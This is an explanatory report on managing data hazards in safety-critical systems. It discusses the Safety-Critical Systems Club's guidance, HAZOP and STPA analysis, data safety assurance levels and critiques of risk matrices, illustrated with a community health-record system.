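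The Safety-Critical Systems Club organises its tables of treatments partly by data property, so a team that chooses the wrong property may miss a useful technique. Counts of lost properties across accidents are also unreliable if different people would label the same accident differently. The worst confusion is likely to arise between organisations. A hospital that asks a supplier for a drug library with "integrity" may want correct limits, while the supplier may promise only that the file will arrive unaltered. The hospital would do better to require that every limit match the list its pharmacists have signed.

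## Finding hazards that arise from data

Once a team has listed its data artefacts, it has to work out which faults in them could hurt someone. In version 3.7 of its guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club describes three ways to do this. A team can review past accidents, work down from the system's functions to the data they need, or work up from each artefact to the effects of losing its properties. The club demonstrates them on an imaginary health-record system.

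### The health-record system

A manufacturer is building the system for community health services, which treat people at home or in local clinics. Staff will use it to manage referrals, book appointments, record visits and write letters. Family doctors will send in referrals, and hospitals will send in patients' results, which the club calls outcome measures. Health workers will enter the measurements they take on home visits, and patients will be able to enter their own details through a website. The system will also send electronic prescriptions to pharmacies.

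The manufacturer and the health organisation that buys the system face different hazards. The manufacturer's main concern is its test data. While it is showing clients an early prototype, nobody makes clinical decisions from the data, so mistakes are harmless. Later, test data helps to show whether the finished system is fit for use, and a set with too little variety could let a dangerous fault through. The health organisation is more concerned with live data from other organisations. The club thinks that if a hospital mixes up two results, there will be few chances to catch the mistake after they arrive, so it gives these results a higher assurance level than the test data.

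The club also suggests asking whether the new system will remove an existing safeguard. If results used to arrive on paper, a receptionist who knew the patients might have noticed one in the wrong folder, but an automatic import removes that check. Someone who studies only the new system could easily miss this hazard, because the safeguard was part of the old one.

The NHS safety case for the Core Information Standard, which covers shared care records, warns that data may be absent, incorrect, conflicting, or present but not found, and that these hazards depend on the design of each shared record system. The NHS also lists errors from connected systems as a hazard for the health organisation, and says that adding data from local authorities has increased the risk. It warns that a read-only shared record can only reflect what other systems supply, so nobody should treat it as the single source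 of truth.

### Past accidents, functions and artefacts

Reviewing past accidents takes the least effort, and the club recommends it for every system regardless of risk. In the example, the manufacturer briefs everyone involved on problems such as ageing data and default values. The health organisation does the same and adds lessons from its own accidents.

The club's catalogue contains two cases that would suit such a briefing. In 2021 the laboratory company Immensa gave negative Covid-19 results to about 43,000 people who had the virus. A record system would probably have accepted these results, because a wrong negative looks the same as a right one. The team might ask how to detect a run of wrong results from one laboratory, perhaps by comparing its share of positives with that of others. In 2014 a hospital in Dallas mistakenly sent home a man with Ebola, who later died. Two nurses caught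 the disease and survived. The club lists completeness and format among the data properties lost in this case, so the team might ask whether the next member of staff will see a warning in a form they can use.

Version 3.7 made this review compulsory for anyone claiming compliance. Version 4.0 uses "should" instead, so organisations can omit the review if they document the reasons and implications and get approval.

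To work down from functions, a team asks what data each function depends on and which properties that data must have. For example, before giving an injection, a nurse may check a screen that shows the patient's identity, allergies, current drugs and latest results. The list of allergies has to be complete and the results have to be recent. The club considers this the simplest approach for a system with few safety-related functions. It can also reveal artefacts the team forgot to list, such as the allergies.

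Working up from artefacts can reveal uses of the data that nobody had considered. Suppose a hospital sends a wrong result and corrects it an hour later. The nurse's screen now shows the right figure, but the system has already put the wrong one in a letter to the patient's doctor, who changes a prescription. A team that looked only at the screen would think the correction had solved the problem.

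According to the club, one of these two approaches may be enough for a low-risk system, but teams should use both, at least to some degree, when the risk is medium or high. The manufacturer in the example works down from functions such as clinical screens and up from the data flowing in and out.

### How a HAZOP works

One way to work up from artefacts is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI developed the method for its plants. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) dates this to the 1960s, though other accounts say the 1970s. A team from different disciplines takes one part of the system at a time and combines something that part should do with a guideword. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve with too much flow. The team then discusses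 what could cause the deviation, what would follow and what would prevent harm.

A HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, not for component failures, as *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) explains. This suits data, which can be wrong even when no component has failed. But the usual guidewords do not suit every system. The study of the unmanned vehicle found no guidewords for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle and concluded that the method would need changes.

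The Safety-Critical Systems Club pairs each data property with its own guidewords. Integrity, for example, has "loss", "partial loss", "incorrect" and "multiple". Version 3.7 of the Club's guidance has 23 properties with between two and ten guidewords each, for a total of 132 pairs. At five minutes a pair, a team would need 11 hours for one artefact and 440 hours for 40. Selecting properties beforehand saves much of this time, but for a high-risk system the team should explain why leaving out the others does not make the system less safe.

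Some pairings of property and guideword are odd. "Too late" appears beside traceability but not beside timeliness, which has only "loss" and "partial loss". It is unclear what "multiple" integrity means. The club gives related words for each property, such as "untainted" and "undistorted" for integrity, but these do not explain the guidewords. It would help if the study leader agreed on meanings with the team beforehand, because otherwise the team may spend its time arguing about vocabulary.

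### A test result worked through

Suppose the results that hospitals send to the record system include the level of potassium in a patient's blood. A normal level is roughly 3.5 to 5.3 millimoles per litre, and a level above 6.5 can stop the heart. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| Property | Guideword | Cause | Effect | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Incorrect | A nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a blood sample | A patient with a level of 6.8 appears to have 4.1 and gets no treatment | The system matches each result to a patient by name, date of birth and NHS number |
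| Completeness | Partial loss | The import drops the laboratory's comment that the sample was damaged, which can raise the reading | A doctor treats a patient whose level is normal | None |
| Resolution | Insufficient | The import rounds results to whole numbers | Levels of 5.6 and 6.4 both appear as 6, so a mild rise looks like a near-emergency, or the reverse | The hospital's letter gives the exact figure |
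| Timeliness | Loss | Messages wait in a queue over the weekend | A doctor sees Friday's dangerous result on Monday | The laboratory telephones very high results |
| Sequencing | Incorrect | The system sorts results by arrival instead of by when staff took the sample | A delayed older result appears to be the latest, so a rising level seems to be falling | Each result shows the sample date in small type |
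| Availability | Loss | The import rejects all of one hospital's results after a software update | The screen shows last month's normal result | The system records rejections in a log |
| Intended destination | Incorrect | The hospital has the patient's old clinic on file | Nobody who is treating the patient sees the result | The old clinic may forward it |
| Goldilocks | Too much | The hospital resends a year of results after a fault | One new dangerous result is lost among thousands of old ones | The system highlights abnormal results |

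The defences column deserves the most scepticism. Matching the name, date of birth and NHS number does not catch a wrong label, because all the details on it belong to a real patient. Comparing each result with the patient's earlier ones would be more useful, since a jump from 4.1 to 6.8 in a week would justify another test whether the cause was a mix-up or an illness. Highlighting abnormal results doesn't help much if the resent batch contains hundreds of them.

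The manufacturer also can't fill in this column alone. It knows how the import works, but it may not know whether the laboratory telephones urgent results at weekends. The health organisation can find that out, but it may not know that the import rounds numbers. The two would need to do at least part of the study together.

### Faults that are typical of data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club also lists problems that occur only in data or are more common there. A team can use the list early in a project, before the design is detailed enough for a full HAZOP.

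Default values are one such problem. A field may keep a starting value that someone should have replaced, or a program may fill a gap in a record when it transfers it. Suppose the health-record system enters 70 kilograms for any patient without a recorded weight. A patient who weighs 45 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram should get 675 milligrams, but would get 1,050. A default of 0 would be safer because a nurse would see that it was wrong. The club recommends designing the data so that it records whether each value is valid.

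A sentinel is a value with a special meaning, usually that a record or file has ended. Suppose a laboratory marks the end of each file with 00000, and the 180th of 300 results has 00000 as its real sample number. The import stops there and loses the last 121 results. A program can also fail to recognise a sentinel and read past the end of the file, perhaps into another patient's data. The club considers sentinels a particular risk in old systems and datasets, where whoever chose the value may not have foreseen the data that followed.

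Two patients with similar names may share one record, which the club calls aliasing. A doctor could then prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it because the other patient's details have replaced the warning. The reverse, disassociation, happens when one patient has two records, and the doctor may read the one that doesn't mention the allergy. The club recommends unique identifiers for both problems. If a system has to match people by name and date of birth instead, a stricter matching rule merges fewer records but gives more patients two records, so the team should consider both hazards before changing the rule.

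Poor data can also mask faults in software. If a clinic's blood pressure monitor often gives wrong readings, staff may blame it when the record system produces a wrong figure. Replacing the monitor would leave the software fault in place. The club suggests testing with datasets of suitable size and quality, but admits this may be difficult.

Bias is a systematic inaccuracy that comes from how people collect, process or interpret data. Suppose 100 patients are recovering from surgery, and only 60 are well enough to enter a recovery score on the website. They average 8 out of 10, while the other 40 would have averaged 3. Every score in the system is correct, but the system reports an average of 8 when the true average is 6, and the clinic may reduce its home visits as a result. The club says no check for bias is perfect, although statistical and completeness checks may help.

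### When a system keeps rejecting bad data

The team in the 2020 HAZOP had the club's data guidewords but overlooked what would happen if a system kept rejecting bad data for a long time or was overloaded with data. The study leader noticed both gaps.

Suppose a hospital updates its laboratory software at 6 pm on a Friday, and the new version writes dates differently. The health-record system rejects every result because the date is invalid. At 40 results an hour, it rejects 2,520 by 9 am on Monday. If one in 100 is urgent, about 25 patients need attention without their doctors knowing. Each rejection is correct, and the screens look normal because they still show the last valid results.

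The club does not explain why the team missed this. One likely reason is that a HAZOP table encourages people to stop when they find a defence. They write that a wrong result might reach a doctor, add that the system will reject it, and move on to the next row. But rejecting the result only replaces a loss of integrity with a loss of availability. A team can guard against this by asking what would happen if each defence operated continuously for a day or a week. In the example, an alarm after 20 rejections in a row would reveal the problem within half an hour.

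In version 3.4, two years after the study, the Safety-Critical Systems Club added the guideword "insufficient" and the Goldilocks property. "Insufficient" might lead a team to the problem, since a system that rejects everything ends up with too little data. But neither addition prompts the team to consider how long the shortage might last, so the outcome still depends on someone thinking of it.

### Hazards from correct data

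Data can contribute to harm even when it has no faults. The fourth of the six principles in version 4.0 requires organisations to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that arises from a system's use of data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club adapted it from software safety principles by Hawkins and colleagues. The first principle covers how data contributes to a system's hazards, and the fourth adds hazards that the design introduces through the way it uses the data.

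The club's example is a ship's chart display that hides small features when the crew zooms out. Suppose the screen is 1,000 pixels wide and a reef is 100 metres across. When the screen shows 10 kilometres of sea, each pixel covers 10 metres and the reef is ten pixels wide. When it shows 200 kilometres, each pixel covers 200 metres and the reef may disappear. A crew planning a route at that scale could draw a line through the reef, even though the chart data is accurate, complete and up to date.

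A HAZOP of the chart data could easily miss this hazard. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the method assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design, and the stored chart does not deviate from its design. The team can solve this by analysing the image on the screen as a separate artefact. The missing reef then becomes an ordinary entry in the HAZOP table, as a partial loss of completeness.

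The same thing could happen in the health-record system. Suppose it plots several blood tests on one graph, 10 centimetres high, with a scale from 0 to 100. A rise in potassium from 4.0 to 6.8 would move the line by less than 3 millimetres, and a busy doctor might well read the line as flat. The club advises the health organisation to ask which properties matter in the data that users see, as well as in the data that the system receives. A team that follows this advice has a reasonable chance of noticing the problem with the graph.

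Version 4.0 sets six objectives under this principle, and the evidence for five of them is an "Unintended Behaviours Report". An organisation could write this report without searching thoroughly, so an assessor should ask how the team searched as well as what it found.

### Other methods

The remaining objective concerns failures of key data properties. The Safety-Critical Systems Club asks for a "Data-focussed Functional Failure Analysis" to meet it, and notes that this needs further development. In functional failure analysis, analysts normally consider what happens if the system doesn't perform a function, performs it when it shouldn't, or performs it wrongly. If the function is to show a doctor the latest potassium result, the screen might show nothing, show a result for a patient who has had no test, or show the wrong figure.

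This method is much quicker than a data HAZOP. A system with 30 functions needs 90 questions, while a data HAZOP has 132 pairs to consider for a single artefact. But "the wrong figure" does not point to rounding, mislabelled samples or default values, so the team has to think of these itself. Adding the data properties to the questions, as the club seems to intend, should help with this. The method is also likely to overlook test data, which no function uses once the system is live.

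System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the actions that people and machines take to control a process, then ask when it would be unsafe to omit, take or mistime each one, or to stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for causes of these failures, which often include a mistaken belief about the state of the process.

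Suppose the action is a doctor stopping a patient's potassium tablets. Failing to stop them is unsafe when the patient's level is 6.8, and a doctor might continue them because the screen shows last month's 4.1. Asking why the screen is out of date should lead the team to the rejected results, and asking what else might mislead the doctor could lead it to the flat graph. STPA can find hazards when no component or data is faulty, so it probably suits these hazards better than a HAZOP of the stored data. It is less suited to data far from live decisions, such as the date a laboratory last calibrated its equipment, because the team has to trace many steps back from the doctor to reach it.

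Teams can combine the methods. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* applies a HAZOP to the controls of a dam's spillway gate, using a diagram that shows the operator's screen, the gate's motor and the sensor data passing between them. A health organisation could draw a similar diagram of the information passing between doctors, patients and laboratories, then apply the data guidewords to each flow.

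A team without time for a HAZOP can use the Structured What-If Checklist Technique, described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*. A group asks "what if?" questions about the system as a whole, with the help of checklists. The club's list of typical data faults would make a good checklist. Because the technique doesn't go through the system item by item, it is more likely than a HAZOP to miss a fault in a single field, such as the dropped comment about a damaged sample.

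These comparisons are based on how the methods work, not on how many hazards teams found with them. For the 2020 study, the club does not report how many hazards the team found or missed. A useful trial would need several teams for each method, because with only one team each, a difference in results might come from the people. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* warns that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together.

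## Data safety assurance levels

A hazard study of a health-record system can identify hundreds of possible faults, from a blood test under the wrong patient's name to an address without a postcode. The team cannot put the same effort into all of them. The working group's method gives each fault a data safety assurance level (DSAL) from 0 to 4, which determines how much effort it should get.

Version 4.0 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance defines the data safety assurance level (DSAL) as an indication of "the level of rigour with which relevant data properties should be demonstrated". A team may accept the risk as it stands at DSAL0, but by DSAL4 it needs strong evidence that the data has the properties safety depends on.

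The Safety-Critical Systems Club created the data safety assurance level (DSAL) to get round the problem of estimating likelihood where there may be no failure rates, according to version 3.7 of its guidance. Engineers can measure how often a relay wears out, for example, but an incorrect limit in a drug library is wrong from the day someone types it until someone corrects it.

A DSAL indicates how thoroughly to check data, not the quality of the data. Two hospitals could each hold 10,000 blood group records at DSAL4, one set with no errors and the other with 200. Both sets would need equally thorough checks, and the hospitals could find the difference only by doing them.

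### Severity and likelihood

In version 3.7's default method, the team grades each risk by severity of harm and by likelihood, before any new treatment, then reads the DSAL from a matrix. Each severity grade also has an environmental equivalent, from minor to wide and catastrophic impact.

| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury or temporary discomfort for one or two people | DSAL1 | DSAL0 | DSAL0 |
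| Moderate | Minor injuries to several people, or one serious injury | DSAL2 | DSAL1 | DSAL0 |
| Significant | Minor injuries to many people, or a few serious injuries | DSAL3 | DSAL2 | DSAL1 |
| Major | Serious injuries to a number of people, or one death | DSAL4 | DSAL3 | DSAL2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, possibly among the general public | DSAL4 | DSAL4 | DSAL3 |

One step in severity changes the DSAL as much as one step in likelihood, except at the ends of the scale, 0 and 4. A risk that could kill one person is never rated below DSAL2, and one that could kill several is never rated below DSAL3, however good the defences.

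To grade likelihood, the team considers five characteristics.

| Characteristic | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | An accident is very likely from a use that the team already knows about | An accident is possible from a use that people might make of the data | Harm could come only by lengthy and indirect routes |
| Dependency | The application relies on the data completely | It relies on the data indirectly | It relies on the data very little |
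| Prevention | Guarding against errors is difficult or impossible | Guarding against errors is possible | Guarding against errors is easy |
| Detection | There is little or no chance that anything else will detect an error | Some other people or systems check the data | Many other people or systems check the data |
| Correction | Correcting or working around an error is difficult or impossible | It is possible | It is easy |

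"Likelihood" is a slightly misleading name for the rows of the DSAL matrix, which grade how easily a data error would lead to harm once made, not how often the data is wrong. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses the word in its usual sense, on a scale from "very low", a negligible chance of the event, to "very high", a near certainty. Suppose a hospital's records hardly ever contain a wrong blood group, but nothing would stop such an error from killing the patient. The NHS matrix gives this 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, because the consequence is major but the likelihood is very low. The DSAL matrix gives it the top grade, because the likelihood is high in the club's sense.

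### The lowest likelihood decides

The five characteristics will often give different likelihoods. The club's rule is to take the lowest. The club admits this may seem odd, since safety engineers usually prefer the more cautious figure. The rule makes sense if an accident is a chain of events. A wrong blood group harms a patient only if the hospital relies on it and nobody notices the mistake in time. Breaking the chain at any point prevents the harm, so one strong defence should be enough.

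A defence counts only if it is in place. If a programmer could easily add a check but has not done so, the team cannot use the prevention row to claim a low likelihood. Similarly, the detection row counts only if somebody acts on the errors that the checks find. Proximity and dependency apply to any data, but the other three rows may give no benefit.

Suppose a hospital chooses blood for transfusions from the group in the patient's record, with no other check. An error could kill one patient, so the severity is major. The likelihood is high in every row, which gives DSAL4. If the laboratory tests a fresh sample before each transfusion, another system is checking the data, so the likelihood in the detection row falls to medium and the level falls to DSAL3. If the hospital plans to introduce the test next year, the level stays at DSAL4 until the test is in use.

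The level now depends on the test. If the hospital later drops the test, the record goes back to DSAL4, although nothing in the record has changed. A justification for a DSAL should therefore list the defences it relies on.

### Levels for the health-record system

In the club's health-record example, the manufacturer assigns DSAL0 to the prototype's test data and DSAL1 to the finished system's test data. It reaches DSAL1 by rating the likelihood as medium, because later trials in clinics should catch software faults that the test data misses, and the severity as moderate, because a fault could delay the detection of a serious condition or prolong a recovery.

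For the results it receives from hospitals, the health organisation rates the likelihood as high, because its system is unlikely to catch a mix-up. It expects that an error could cause serious injury but not, realistically, death, so it again rates the severity as moderate. High likelihood and moderate severity give DSAL2.

The second rating doesn't seem to follow the club's rule. A high likelihood requires every applicable row to be high, but the health organisation explains the rating only by the difficulty of detecting errors, and the example doesn't include its ratings for the other rows. A doctor who sees a strange result may well repeat the test before acting on it, which would make the proximity medium and the level DSAL1.

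The severity is also open to question. If the results include the potassium levels from the earlier hazard study, an error could stop a patient's heart, which would make the severity major and the level DSAL4. The health organisation could make potassium a separate artefact to avoid treating every result so strictly.

### The organisational data risk score

The organisational data risk (ODR) grade also runs from 0 to 4, so it can be confused with the data safety assurance level. It measures one organisation's overall exposure to data risk on a project. Teams usually work it out early, before studying individual artefacts. The club's form has eight questions, each with five possible answers that carry points. In the example, the manufacturer and the health organisation both fill in the form for the same system.

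| Question | Possible points | Manufacturer | Health organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe could an accident be, and how directly could data cause it? | 1–16 | 4 | 4 |
| What would an accident mean for the organisation and the public? | 1–16 | 2 | 4 |
| How much responsibility does the organisation have for data safety? | 1–12 | 2 | 12 |
| What laws and regulation apply? | 1–10 | 4 | 4 |
| How mature is the organisation in data safety? | 1–10 | 2 | 7 |
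| How widely do people use the data, and who are they? | 1–12 | 4 | 4 |
| How large, complex and novel is the data? | 1–10 | 4 | 4 |
| How clear are the boundaries and interfaces? | 1–10 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8–96 | 26 | 43 |

A total of 14 or less is ODR0, 15 to 21 is ODR1, 22 to 37 is ODR2, 38 to 47 is ODR3, and 48 or more is ODR4. The manufacturer is therefore at ODR2 and the health organisation at ODR3.

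The possible harm to patients is the same in both columns, and the 17-point gap comes entirely from the organisations' circumstances. The manufacturer plans to sell the system on the condition that its client takes final responsibility for patient safety. The health organisation would face the publicity and most of the claims after an accident. It has only recently learned to apply the NHS standard for organisations that deploy health software, and it expects some senior managers to resist the cost. These are good reasons for the health organisation to plan more work, but they don't help identify which data needs the most care.

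The ODR helps an organisation decide how much data safety work to plan. At ODR0, it needs to do no further work. At ODR2, the manufacturer's internal policy requires a separate section on data in its clinical risk management plan. The DSAL then determines how rigorously to treat a particular risk or artefact. No formula connects the two grades, so an ODR3 organisation can have plenty of data at DSAL0.

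The form has a weakness near the bottom of the scale. If the first three answers add up to 6 or less, the organisation ignores the other five. The manufacturer's first three add up to 8. If it had been more optimistic on the first question and chosen the next answer down, for a minor accident by indirect routes, they would have added up to 6. Its total would have dropped from 26 to 6 and its grade from ODR2 to ODR0, and the work would have ended before anyone looked at the test data.

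A serious hazard can also receive a low total. Data that could directly cause a death scores 8 on the first question. With the lowest possible answers to the rest, the total is 15, or ODR1, which the club describes as low risk. This combination is unlikely, because few organisations could expect a death to attract little interest. But the matrix would give the same data at least DSAL2, so a low ODR is not a good reason to skip the DSALs.

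### Comparison with integrity levels

IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for each of its four safety integrity levels, which apply to safety functions. A function that works continuously at level 4 must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average. The DSAL has no such number. The club instead compares the DSAL with systematic capability, IEC 61508's grade for how well a component's development has guarded against design mistakes, and with the development assurance levels for aircraft equipment. The aircraft levels run from A, for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for equipment with no effect on safety.

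Under ISO 26262, car makers set integrity levels from the severity of the injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The driver's ability to prevent harm resembles the club's detection and correction rows. The DSAL has no equivalent for frequency of exposure, so an artefact that doctors use once a year can have the same level as one they use every minute.

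Data safety assurance levels (DSALs) and safety integrity levels have similar numbering, but the scales are not equivalent. In version 2.0 of the guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club added a discussion of how they relate, but version 3.7 still leaves each project to work out its own mapping and record it in the data safety management plan. A level 3 function therefore does not necessarily need DSAL3 data.

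Aircraft designers can sometimes replace one function at a high level with two independent functions at a lower level, such as two at B for one at A. The Safety-Critical Systems Club rejects this for DSALs, partly because the method already takes the second source into account. In the transfusion example, the fresh blood test lowers the record from DSAL4 to DSAL3 because the laboratory no longer relies completely on the record. If a team then argued that two DSAL3 sources could each drop to DSAL2, it would be counting the second source twice.

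The club's other reason is that such trades belong in the system's design. If engineers add an independent function, they should first change the functions' levels and then reassess the data.

### Matching the levels of data and software

A project that has integrity levels for its software and DSALs for its data has to check that these levels are compatible. The club's two suggested questions about the boundary between data and software also help with this check.

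If data could make the software behave unsafely, the team has to decide what DSAL the data needs for the software to work correctly. For example, an old infusion pump might crash when its library contains a drug name longer than 20 characters. The hospital could give the library a higher DSAL that reflects the danger of a crash, or the manufacturer could change the software to reject long names. Changing the software may be the only option if the data's supplier will not give any assurance. The manufacturer then has to develop and test the change to a suitable software level. If no specific check would solve the problem, it may have to redevelop all the software to that level.

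Software that could damage the data needs an appropriate assurance level. A program that only copies a file is less of a concern than one that converts units or calculates new values. Strong checksums can largely remove the risk of undetected corruption if they survive the processing and are checked at the end, but they do not protect against late messages. The checking software also needs the level that the hazard requires.

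This last point is relevant to the loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines. The signallers' screen was meant to compensate for a level 2 computer, but it depended on the same program. Asking what level the checking software had reached would have given an engineer a reason to find out where the screen got its information.

### When one favourable answer lowers the level

The rule that the lowest likelihood sets the level is the easiest part of the method to criticise. Suppose a team rates four of the rows for a blood group record as high but rates detection as low, because five members of staff look at the record before a transfusion. The level falls from DSAL4 to DSAL2. If all five compare the blood bag with the same wrong record, they will all find a match, and the patient will still receive the wrong blood.

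The table has five rows with three possible answers each, so there are 243 ways to complete it. Only one gives a high likelihood, 31 give medium and 211 give low. Real assessments will not spread evenly over these combinations, but the rule tends to give lower levels, especially when every row applies.

It also makes the level more sensitive to rows marked too low than to rows marked too high. Suppose an artefact should be marked "high" in all five rows, and an assessor has an independent 10% chance of marking each one too low. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and one is nearly always enough to lower the level. Marking a row too high often changes nothing, because another row is already lower.

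The club's main protection is the condition that a defence must be in place, without which the correction row would be misleading. A wrong blood group is very easy to correct by typing a new letter, but that does not help a patient if nobody knows the letter is wrong. Read strictly, the condition means that the correction row counts only when somebody will find the error in time. The condition works less well for the five members of staff, whose check exists but cannot work. A team needs to ask whether the checkers have an independent source of information, and the table does not prompt this question.

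A sensible precaution is to work out the level again without the most favourable row. If the level changes by two, as in the blood group example, the team should ask for evidence that the defence works. This is better than taking the highest likelihood, because every artefact that a system relies on completely would then count as high likelihood, even behind an excellent defence, and teams would have little reason to build defences.

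### Criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices have a poor reputation among some risk analysts, largely because of *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by Louis Anthony Cox. According to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox called range compression. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses Cox's example of fuel leaks to show that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order.

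These faults persist in practice. A review in JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, examined 30 oil industry papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice. The known deficiencies it listed included range compression and people's tendency to choose the middle of a scale.

The DSAL matrix compresses ranges too. "Several deaths" covers three deaths and 300, and a risk of either can be DSAL4.

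It can also rank two risks in the wrong order, because it ignores how often errors happen. Suppose a hospital relies completely on its blood groups and its scores for patients' risk of falling, and nothing else would catch an error in either. In 100 years, wrong blood groups kill one patient and wrong fall scores lead to 2,000 broken hips, or 20 a year. If the team grades each accident separately, blood groups are DSAL4 and fall scores only DSAL2.

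The club could fairly reply that a DSAL is a guide to rigour, and that nobody should use it to rank total harm. Teams often do not know how many errors their data contains, and finding out is part of the work the DSAL calls for. But the club also says that teams may accept DSAL0 risks without treatment, which amounts to a judgement about total harm. Suppose 1% of 100,000 appointment letters a year have the wrong date, and one in 500 of the resulting late appointments leads to a serious injury. That is two serious injuries a year. Each is of moderate severity and happens indirectly, so the level is DSAL0. Before accepting a DSAL0 risk, a team should at least estimate how often the error will occur.

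### Rigour without a failure rate

Integrity levels attract a different criticism when faults are systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in design or preparation rather than wear. More careful work should reduce such mistakes, but nobody can say by how much, and a rigorous process can still produce the wrong answer. EASA's *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017) summarises 58 comments from companies, national authorities and individuals on a proposed rule change. Some commenters thought it controversial to make the level of confidence in a development process a "safety objective".

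The DSAL is less vulnerable to this than a level with a numerical target, because the club makes no claim about error rates. The drawback is that a DSAL3 dataset is not guaranteed to have fewer errors than a DSAL1 dataset.

For some data, a team can estimate the error rate as well as relying on rigour. It is hard to estimate how many faults remain in a program, but a hospital can retest the blood groups of 3,000 randomly chosen patients. If all 3,000 records are correct, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its blood group records are wrong. A file of 60 settings is too small for this, so the hospital should check every setting.

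### Differences between assessors

The grades rely on words such as "several" and "many", which people interpret differently. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people's understanding of such descriptions can vary hugely even with specific guidelines on what the terms mean.

The severity table adds to the ambiguity. It rates "a few serious injuries" as significant and "serious injuries affecting a number of people" as major, so two careful assessors could disagree about an accident that seriously injures three people. If they also disagree about whether three checks count as "some" or "many", one could choose significant severity and low likelihood, which gives DSAL1, and the other major severity and medium likelihood, which gives DSAL3.

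*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* also mentions Hubbard's finding that 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If assessors used the severity scale this way, three-quarters of their ratings would be significant or major, and the matrix would do little to distinguish between them.

### Changing the method

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's general reply to these objections is that teams should adapt the method. Version 3.4 of the guidance added a paragraph encouraging projects to develop their own ways of grading severity and likelihood and of combining them. For example, a project could replace "a few" with "two to five", which would settle many of the arguments between assessors. The club asks every project to confirm that its matrix suits the application, even if it keeps the default one, and to record any changes in the data safety management plan.

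Version 3.7 has an appendix with two other ways to calculate likelihood, one of which weights the five characteristics. A simple example of weighting shows how much the choice of method matters. In this example, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and an average above 2.5 is high and one below 1.5 is low. The blood group record with four high rows and one low row averages 13 ÷ 5, or 2.6, which is high and gives DSAL4. If detection counts three times as much as each of the other rows, the average is 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, which is medium and gives DSAL3. The club's default rule gives DSAL2 for the same record.

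Weighting stops one doubtful answer from dominating, but it gives too little credit to a defence that works. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and averaging assumes without evidence that the step from low to medium equals the step from medium to high. Freedom to adapt the method also lets a team that dislikes an expensive DSAL3 look for a method that gives DSAL2. Choosing the method before seeing any results would remove most of that temptation.

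The matrix and the lowest-likelihood rule were informative in version 3.7, so projects could already use something else. Version 4.0 defines the DSAL in Volume 1 but puts the advice on assigning levels in Volume 2, which is informative. A project therefore does not have to follow the lowest-likelihood rule to conform to version 4.0, but it must establish and justify its DSALs, carry them through each level of the design and satisfy them. A team that took its levels from the version 3.7 matrix should name that edition in its justification.

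## Treatments, evidence and claims of conformance

The DSAL sets how thoroughly a team should deal with a risk, and the team then has to decide how to respond. Version 3.7 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance describes four responses: avoid, accept, transfer and treat.

To avoid a risk, a team changes the design or how people use the system so that the risk no longer arises. For example, the health-record system could leave a missing weight blank instead of filling in 70 kilograms. If a very serious risk has no adequate treatment, avoiding it may mean cancelling the project. Accepting a risk means leaving it as it is. The club expects this mainly at DSAL0, when further reduction would cost too much, and wants a justification for accepting anything higher. Treating a risk means reducing its severity, its likelihood or both.

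An organisation transfers a risk by passing ownership of the consequences to someone else, for example by buying insurance. This is the least convincing response to a safety risk, because insurance pays for an injury without making it less likely. Transfer protects patients only if the risk goes to someone better able to control it.

### The tables of techniques

Version 3.7 has 13 general measures for treating risks, such as defining who owns the data, and eight tables of more detailed techniques, 107 in all. The tables cover the design of systems and data, verification, migration between systems, checking, test data, and paper and electronic storage.

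Each row lists the data categories and properties that a technique suits, with a rating for each level from DSAL1 to DSAL4. The rating is "highly recommended", "recommended" or a dash. A dash means the team should consider the technique but the club gives no general advice. A technique is relevant if it suits the artefact's category and at least one of the properties the artefact needs. Built-in testing, in which software tests its own data, suits dynamic data that needs integrity, completeness or verifiability. The club highly recommends it at DSAL3 and DSAL4, recommends it at DSAL2 and gives it a dash at DSAL1.

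Suppose the health organisation looks up techniques for protecting the integrity of the results it receives from hospitals, which are dynamic data at DSAL2. The club highly recommends four: checking samples of the data, reviewing the data by eye, comparing the system's output with its input, and getting the same information from diverse sources. If a nurse has put the wrong patient's label on a blood sample, the output will still match the input. A second source will reveal the mistake only if it goes back to the patient, as a fresh blood sample would. The team therefore has to check whether each technique addresses the cause of the particular hazard.

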